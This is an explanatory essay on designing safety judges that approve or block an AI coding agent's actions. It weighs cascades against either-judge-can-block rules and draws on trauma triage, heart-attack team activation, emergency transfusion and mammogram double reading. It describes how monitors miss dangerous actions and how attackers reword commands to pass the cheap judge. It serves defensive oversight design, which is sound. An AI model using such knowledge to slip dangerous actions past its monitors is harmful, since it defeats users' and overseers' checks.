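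For irreversible actions, either judge can block. For reversible ones, the deep judge's verdict is final, though the agent can start work before it arrives. To save compute, a harness can use an ordinary cascade for reversible actions and cancel the deep judge as soon as the cheap judge allows the action.

The user's approval has to be specific, because accepting a vague one would repeat the deep judge's mistake about permission. In Claude Code, a user can clear many blocks by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough, and an approval normally covers one action. Codex lets the user approve a denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still deny it.

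In the branch example, the harness has no information on whether the server keeps recovery logs, so it treats the deletion as irreversible and starts Llama Guard 3 and Safety Sentry at the same time.

Suppose Llama Guard 3 flags the deletion, but Safety Sentry allows it because the request to "clean up old branches" sounds like permission. A cascade would let the agent delete the branches, whereas under the proposed table the harness blocks the command. Llama Guard 3 gives no reason for the flag, so the harness has to supply a standard message telling the agent to list the branches and ask the user. The user can then approve the listed names or explain that the request was only about local copies.

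If the verdicts are reversed, a cascade would release the deletion after 0.15 seconds, before Safety Sentry had started. Under the table's rules, the harness holds the command until Safety Sentry flags it at 1.57 seconds. If Safety Sentry doesn't respond, the harness retries the check and then prompts the user.

The table does not help if both judges wrongly allow the deletion, and shared errors make this more likely than the independence formula predicts. Saving a copy of each branch would protect against this better than adding a third judge. It would also make the deletion reversible, so the harness could use the less strict column next time.

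### The return of false alarms

If either judge can block an action, the false alarms that the deep judge is meant to remove come back. If Claude Code did this for every action, long sessions would often come close to the number of blocks that makes auto mode pause.

The trade-off is also poor for ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, replacing the cascade with this rule would cause about 780 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous action it stops. If one in 20 is dangerous and the judges' error rates stay the same, the number of extra false alarms per additional stop falls to about 15.

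The error rates probably would not stay the same in a risky group of actions, because a cheap judge flags more of them. Groups with a high flag rate benefit most from an early start, but they also get the most false alarms when either judge can block. If 5% of a session's 200 checked actions are risky and the cheap judge flags half of those, the user or the agent has to deal with about five blocks, nearly all unnecessary. If only 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's estimate for all tool calls suggests, there would be about one block.

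A false alarm does less harm when the agent can retry with another safe way to do the task. Retrying doesn't help a user who really wants the remote branches deleted, because every way of deleting them is irreversible. The user then has to answer a question, and the paid-tester study suggests that people answer less carefully as they get more questions.

Designers can also make the cheap judge less strict for irreversible actions. Anthropic's instruction to err on the side of blocking suits a cheap judge whose objections get a second look, but it produces too many blocks when the cheap judge's objection alone is enough to stop an action. With a more balanced instruction, the cheap judge would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions, some of which the deep judge would catch.

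## Clinical studies: acting before the full diagnosis, and two readers who disagree

Doctors also have to act on quick checks before slower ones finish, and to settle disagreements between two experts. Clinical studies cover far more cases than tests of AI judges, and some follow patients long enough to find many of the mistakes.

### Overtriage and undertriage

Triage means quickly deciding who gets scarce attention first. An ambulance crew at a road accident, for example, has a few minutes to choose between an ordinary hospital and a trauma centre, which keeps surgeons and equipment ready for severe injuries. Overtriage is taking a patient with minor injuries to the trauma centre, which wastes its resources, and undertriage is taking a severely injured patient to an ordinary hospital. For an AI judge, overtriage corresponds to a false alarm and undertriage to a miss.

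*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the US targets as at most 35% overtriage and at most 5% undertriage. Trauma systems accept more overtriage because it mainly wastes money and staff time, whereas undertriage can lead to deaths. In a study the guideline cites, severely injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres had 20% lower in-hospital mortality and 25% lower one-year mortality than those treated at ordinary hospitals.

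The crew checks a list of warning signs and chooses the trauma centre if any high-risk sign is present. Each sign alone misses many seriously injured patients. For instance, a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure identifies 37% of serious injuries and wrongly flags 15% of other patients. Using all the signs together catches more serious injuries but raises more false alarms, as happens when either of two judges can block an action.

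Real trauma systems miss the undertriage target by a wide margin. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured people in Ontario from 2009 to 2020. Undertriage was 63.5% and overtriage was 12.3%. Although few patients with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, they made up 52.9% of direct arrivals there because minor injuries are much more common than severe ones. New triage rules initially reduced the undertriage rate by 15.2%, but the rate then rose by 2.4% a year.

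Crews could miss fewer severe injuries by following the rules more strictly, but they would overtriage many more patients. *Under-Triage and Over-Triage Using the Field Triage Guidelines for Injured Patients* (2022), a review of 17 studies, reports that crews' actual decisions for one group of patients produced 33.8% undertriage and 12.2% overtriage. When researchers strictly applied a newer version of the rules to the same patients' records, undertriage fell to 8.9% and overtriage rose to 64.2%. Overtriage was then well above its 35% target, and undertriage was still above its own target.

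When a first decision is wrong, a second one often fails to correct it. The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) describes 146,816 cases in which severely injured patients first went to lower-level trauma centres or non-trauma hospitals. Doctors there could have transferred them to a higher-level centre, but in 58% of cases they did not.

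Training can reduce this error. Mohan, Chang and Fischhoff (2026), in *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines*, randomly assigned 800 US emergency doctors to usual education or to a video game that teaches the transfer rules. Over the next year, the doctors who played the game failed to transfer 49% of severely injured older patients, while the other doctors failed to transfer 57%. There was no clear difference between the groups in a combined measure of deaths and hospital readmissions.

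### Calling the heart team before a cardiologist confirms

The closest clinical parallel to an early start is the treatment of STEMI, a type of heart attack. An artery to the heart is usually blocked, and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows a typical pattern. A specialist team opens the artery with a small balloon in a catheterisation laboratory, ideally within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. At night, the team often has to travel from home.

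In the slower arrangement, an emergency doctor consults a cardiologist, who then summons the team. With early activation, the emergency doctor or ambulance crew summons the team directly, and the cardiologist reviews the case while the team gets ready. If the cardiologist finds that the patient doesn't need the procedure, the team has made a wasted trip but hasn't operated on the patient.

Skipping the routine consultation saves 8.2 minutes on average, according to earlier research cited in *The appropriateness of single page of activation of the cardiac catheterization laboratory*. Savings can be larger when the ambulance crew calls the team before reaching the hospital. *Activation of the Cardiac Catheterization Lab for STEMI Patients* (2017) reports that one hospital averaged 52.5 minutes from arrival to treatment before it let crews do this, and between 33.5 and 39 minutes in each of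 the next four years.

*ED heart attack protocols save time and lives* quotes a doctor whose hospital used to call the cardiologist first and then the team. When staff made both calls at once, 39% of patients were treated within 90 minutes, compared with 16% when staff made the calls one after the other.

Many of these studies compare a hospital before and after a change, so other improvements may explain part of the gain. The direction of the effect is consistent, though. *Using EMS Dispatch to Trigger STEMI Alerts Decreases Door-to-Balloon Times* cites a review that found 18 studies of activation by ambulance crews, all of which reported shorter times to treatment.

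The hospital that let its crews call the team saved about 15 minutes, or 30% of the original time. In the earlier example, starting the deep judge early cut the average delay by only 4%. An early start can save no more than the running time of the shorter step, and a cheap judge runs very briefly compared with a deep one. A consultation or an ambulance journey takes up a much larger share of the time before treatment.

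### False activations and cancelled alerts

Calling the team early did not always cause many more unnecessary activations. At the hospital in the 2017 report, unnecessary activations rose from 19.1% of all activations before the change to 30% in the first year after it, then fell to between 15% and 19%. With practice, the crews may have become better at choosing cases.

Published rates of false activation range from about 5% to 40% (Gibson, Al Kindi and colleagues, *Impact of a Cloud-Based Care Coordination Platform*, 2026). Much of this range comes from differing definitions. Some researchers count every patient without a clearly blocked artery as a false activation, while others count only patients who never had the procedure. The "review" verdicts in Yang's study of AI judges posed the same problem of definition.

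How often the cardiologist stops a false activation also varies greatly. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, 118 of 304 activations (38.8%) were false, but cardiologists cancelled only five. An AI model run on the same ECGs identified 86 of the false activations but missed 20 of the 186 patients who needed the team.

*Acute coronary occlusion among cancelled STEMI alerts* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) describes a Spanish network where cardiologists cancelled far more alerts, 707 of 2,259 (31.3%), which spared those patients an urgent transfer. A doctor or ambulance crew raises an alert and uploads the ECG, and a cardiologist usually begins reviewing it within a few minutes. If the staff disagree, the cardiologist who would perform the procedure has the final say.

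Of 665 cancellations that the researchers studied, 28 (4.2%) were mistakes because the patient turned out to have a newly blocked artery. Most of these patients had only faint signs on the ECG. The true number could be higher, because only 240 of the 665 had the test that shows a blockage directly. Three of the 28 died in hospital, a rate similar to that of the other patients whose cases were cancelled, but the group is too small to show whether the delay did any harm.

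If the network was right about all 1,552 alerts it confirmed, the cardiologists wrongly cancelled about 2% of the real alerts. For comparison, the deep judge in Claude Code released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the cheap judge had flagged.

Gibson and colleagues tested a different way to avoid wasted calls. Emergency doctors at their Montreal hospital could originally summon the team themselves. The hospital then introduced a phone app that sends the ECG and the patient's details to the cardiologist, who decides whether to summon the team. Outside working hours, needless trips to the hospital fell from 8.7% of activations to 4.4%. False activations fell from 10.2% to 7%, though this change could be due to chance.

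Earlier work at the same hospital had found that patients also received treatment sooner with the app. The hospital therefore saved time by speeding up the expert's review without skipping it. The cost calculation for AI judges supported the same approach.

### Effects on deaths

The evidence on deaths is mostly indirect. Gibson and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 17 studies with more than 4,300 patients in which ambulance crews sent the ECG to the hospital ahead of the patient. Treatment began 33 minutes sooner after arrival, and the odds of death were 47% lower. An ECG sent ahead can lead to early activation, but it also helps in other ways, such as improving the diagnosis, so the result does not isolate the effect of early activation.

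A second pooled analysis, *Impact of Smartphone Apps on Reperfusion Times and Clinical Outcomes*, found no clear effect on short-term deaths. Across seven studies of apps that coordinate treatment, the death rate was 3 percentage points lower with the app, but the plausible range was from 7 points lower to 1 point higher. A study needs many more patients to detect a change in deaths than a change in time to treatment.

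### Giving blood before the compatibility test is finished

Summoning a team early only starts the preparations, but doctors giving emergency blood start the treatment itself before the full check is complete. Normally, a laboratory first runs a crossmatch, which tests whether the patient's antibodies react with the donor's red cells. A patient who is bleeding to death cannot wait for the result, so doctors give uncrossmatched blood while the laboratory continues testing. If they don't know the patient's blood type, they use group O red cells, which lack the A and B markers that trigger the most dangerous reactions.

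Serious harm is rare. *Blood Transfusion Management for Patients Treated With Anti-CD38 Monoclonal Antibodies* cites a study of 1,407 patients who received 4,144 units of emergency blood. In that study, 0.3% of patients received incompatible blood. The study reported a 0.02% rate of delayed reactions that destroy red cells, and no immediate ones. The 0.02% is probably a share of units, since one unit in 4,144 is about 0.02%.

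The risk is higher for patients who have had transfusions before, because they may have formed antibodies against other people's red cells. The reaction can also be fatal. *Fatal cold agglutinin-induced haemolytic anaemia* describes a patient with severe anaemia whose rare antibodies attacked the group O cells. The patient died within hours, before tests could have shown that the usual emergency choice was dangerous.

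If the later test finds an incompatibility, the laboratory normally alerts the treating doctor at once. The doctor stops any incompatible unit that is still running, watches for signs of a reaction and switches to compatible blood if the patient still needs a transfusion. This late veto can only limit the harm, because nobody can remove the blood already given.

Doctors accept the risk of transfusing uncrossmatched blood because waiting would probably be worse. When the need is urgent but not life-threatening, they have to weigh the delay against the danger of a reaction. These transfusions can be rare. *Optimizing O red blood cell concentrate usage in the emergency department* counted 193 patients who received uncrossmatched group O cells at a Brussels emergency department over 15 years, or about 13 a year.

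An AI agent seldom faces a comparable emergency. Nobody is harmed if old branches stay on a server for another few seconds. An exception might be an agent that defends a computer network and tries to disconnect a machine during an attack.

Another lesson from the choice of group O cells is to begin, in such cases, with the version of the action least likely to do harm. The harness could let the defending agent block the machine's network traffic at once, which is easy to reverse, but hold a command to erase the machine until the deep judge has finished.

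Hospitals also plan how to stop a treatment that they start before the full diagnosis. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires every trauma centre to have a protocol for giving large amounts of blood quickly. The protocol must state what triggers it, how staff end it and how they preserve unused blood. A harness that starts deep judges early likewise needs a rule for cancelling them.

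### When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram

Breast-screening programmes have long experience with conflicting verdicts. In many of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they suspect cancer, the programme recalls the woman for more tests. When only one of them is suspicious, the programme needs a rule:

- **Either reader can recall.** One suspicious reader is enough.
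- **Consensus.** The two readers discuss the image and agree on a decision.
- **Arbitration.** A third reader or a panel decides.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports results under the first rule for 99,013 mammograms, with neither radiologist knowing the other's verdict. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* uses readings by eight radiologists to estimate the effect of consensus. The table compares each rule with a single reader.

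| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader can recall | 3.0% → 3.6% | 6.2 → 7.0 |
| Consensus | 1.24% → 1.36% | 4.64 → 4.98 |

When either reader could recall a woman, the second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, or 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer. When the readers had to reach consensus, 148 extra recalls led to 37 extra cancers, or three false alarms for each. The two programmes had very different initial recall rates, so the better ratio may not be due entirely to consensus. During consensus discussion, the pair also dismissed one cancer that the first reader had suspected, and it was found only after the screening.

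Arbitration can spare many women a recall. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston reviewed two years of disagreements between readers at one UK screening unit. The unit's arbitration meetings considered 815 women and recalled 312 (38%), of whom 40 had cancer. If one reader's decision had been enough for a recall, all 815 would have had more tests. Some of the 503 women who were not recalled may also have had cancer, which only later follow-up could show.

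A panel can also review cases on which the readers agree. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues described a hospital in Bath that does this, in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*. At weekly meetings, the panel discussed 395 patients, including some whom both readers wanted to recall, and decided not to recall 183. Of the 212 it did recall, 51 had cancer. An AI system could likewise use a third judge to review disruptive blocks, such as those that stop a long overnight task, even when both monitors agree.

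Adding a second radiologist seems to cause far fewer false alarms per extra detection than letting either of Claude Code's judges block an action. If eight actions in 1,000 were dangerous, roughly the rate of cancer in these programmes, switching from the cascade to that rule would cause about 100 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous action it stopped. Both radiologists read carefully and rarely raise an alarm, whereas Claude Code's cheap judge is designed to flag actions readily.

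### The MASAI trial: AI decides how many readers a scan needs

Reading every mammogram twice takes a lot of radiologists' time, so researchers have looked for ways to skip some second readings. An older study, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, paired one radiologist with software that marks suspicious areas. With the software, one radiologist found almost as many cancers as two radiologists (7.02 per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06), but recalled 3.9% of women instead of 3.4%.

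The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer AI that also sorts the scans. According to Lund University, the AI gives each mammogram a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marks suspicious areas for them. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

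The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The readers missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
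| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom readers correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported system found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the lower rate of interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that the system was not much worse than double reading on this measure, and it did, but it does not establish that interval cancers fell.

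An earlier analysis found that the system reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every scan had one or two readings, this means about one in eight went to a second reader.

MASAI is good evidence for sorting cases by risk and giving the riskiest ones more attention, which is also the argument for starting the deep judge early on only some actions. An important difference is that a radiologist read every scan in MASAI, whereas the cheap judge in a cascade releases most actions by itself. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of the sorting from that of the marks on the images. It did not test timing, since screening results are not needed within seconds.

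### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Hospitals know much more about their cases than developers of AI agents know about theirs. Gibson and colleagues note that fewer than 5% of patients with chest pain have a STEMI. They could also use the overtime bills for staff called in from home to count wasted trips. Screening programmes can find many of their misses by counting cancers diagnosed later, but an agent's harmful action may leave no comparable record.

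A tumour's appearance does not adapt to the triage rule, either, but an attacker can reword a command until the cheap judge allows it. If a harness copied MASAI and checked low-risk actions less thoroughly, attackers would try to make dangerous actions look low-risk. The harness could make this harder by also sending a random sample of the actions rated low-risk to the deep judge.

A needless call uses up a hospital's money and its staff's time and attention. *Peculiarities and Consequences of Different Angiographic Patterns of STEMI Patients* examined 2,035 cases in which staff had summoned the heart team. In 20% of them, the team examined the arteries but did not open any. Some of these patients had in fact had a heart attack. The paper also describes how cardiologists can resent being woken at two in the morning "for nothing". Other patients can suffer too. *Effectiveness of a two-tiered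 trauma team activation system* warns that calling a trauma team takes resources away from them.

A deep judge doesn't get tired or resentful, and a wasted run usually costs a few cents, so a harness with enough computing capacity can tolerate a larger share of wasted early starts than a hospital can. But when a judge's objection leads to a question for a person, that person can get tired or resentful, just as hospital staff can.

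Delay also does less harm in most agents' tasks than in treating a heart attack, where it can permanently damage the heart. Hospitals therefore have a much stronger reason to accept false activations in return for speed.

The trauma target of 35% overtriage could therefore be reasonable for early starts but far too high for blocks. In a task with 200 harmless actions, it would allow 70 needless deep runs, which would cost about 56 cents in total with Claude Opus 5.5 and a cached prompt of 10,000 tokens. For blocks, it would let the harness stop 70 harmless actions, and few users would keep such an agent.
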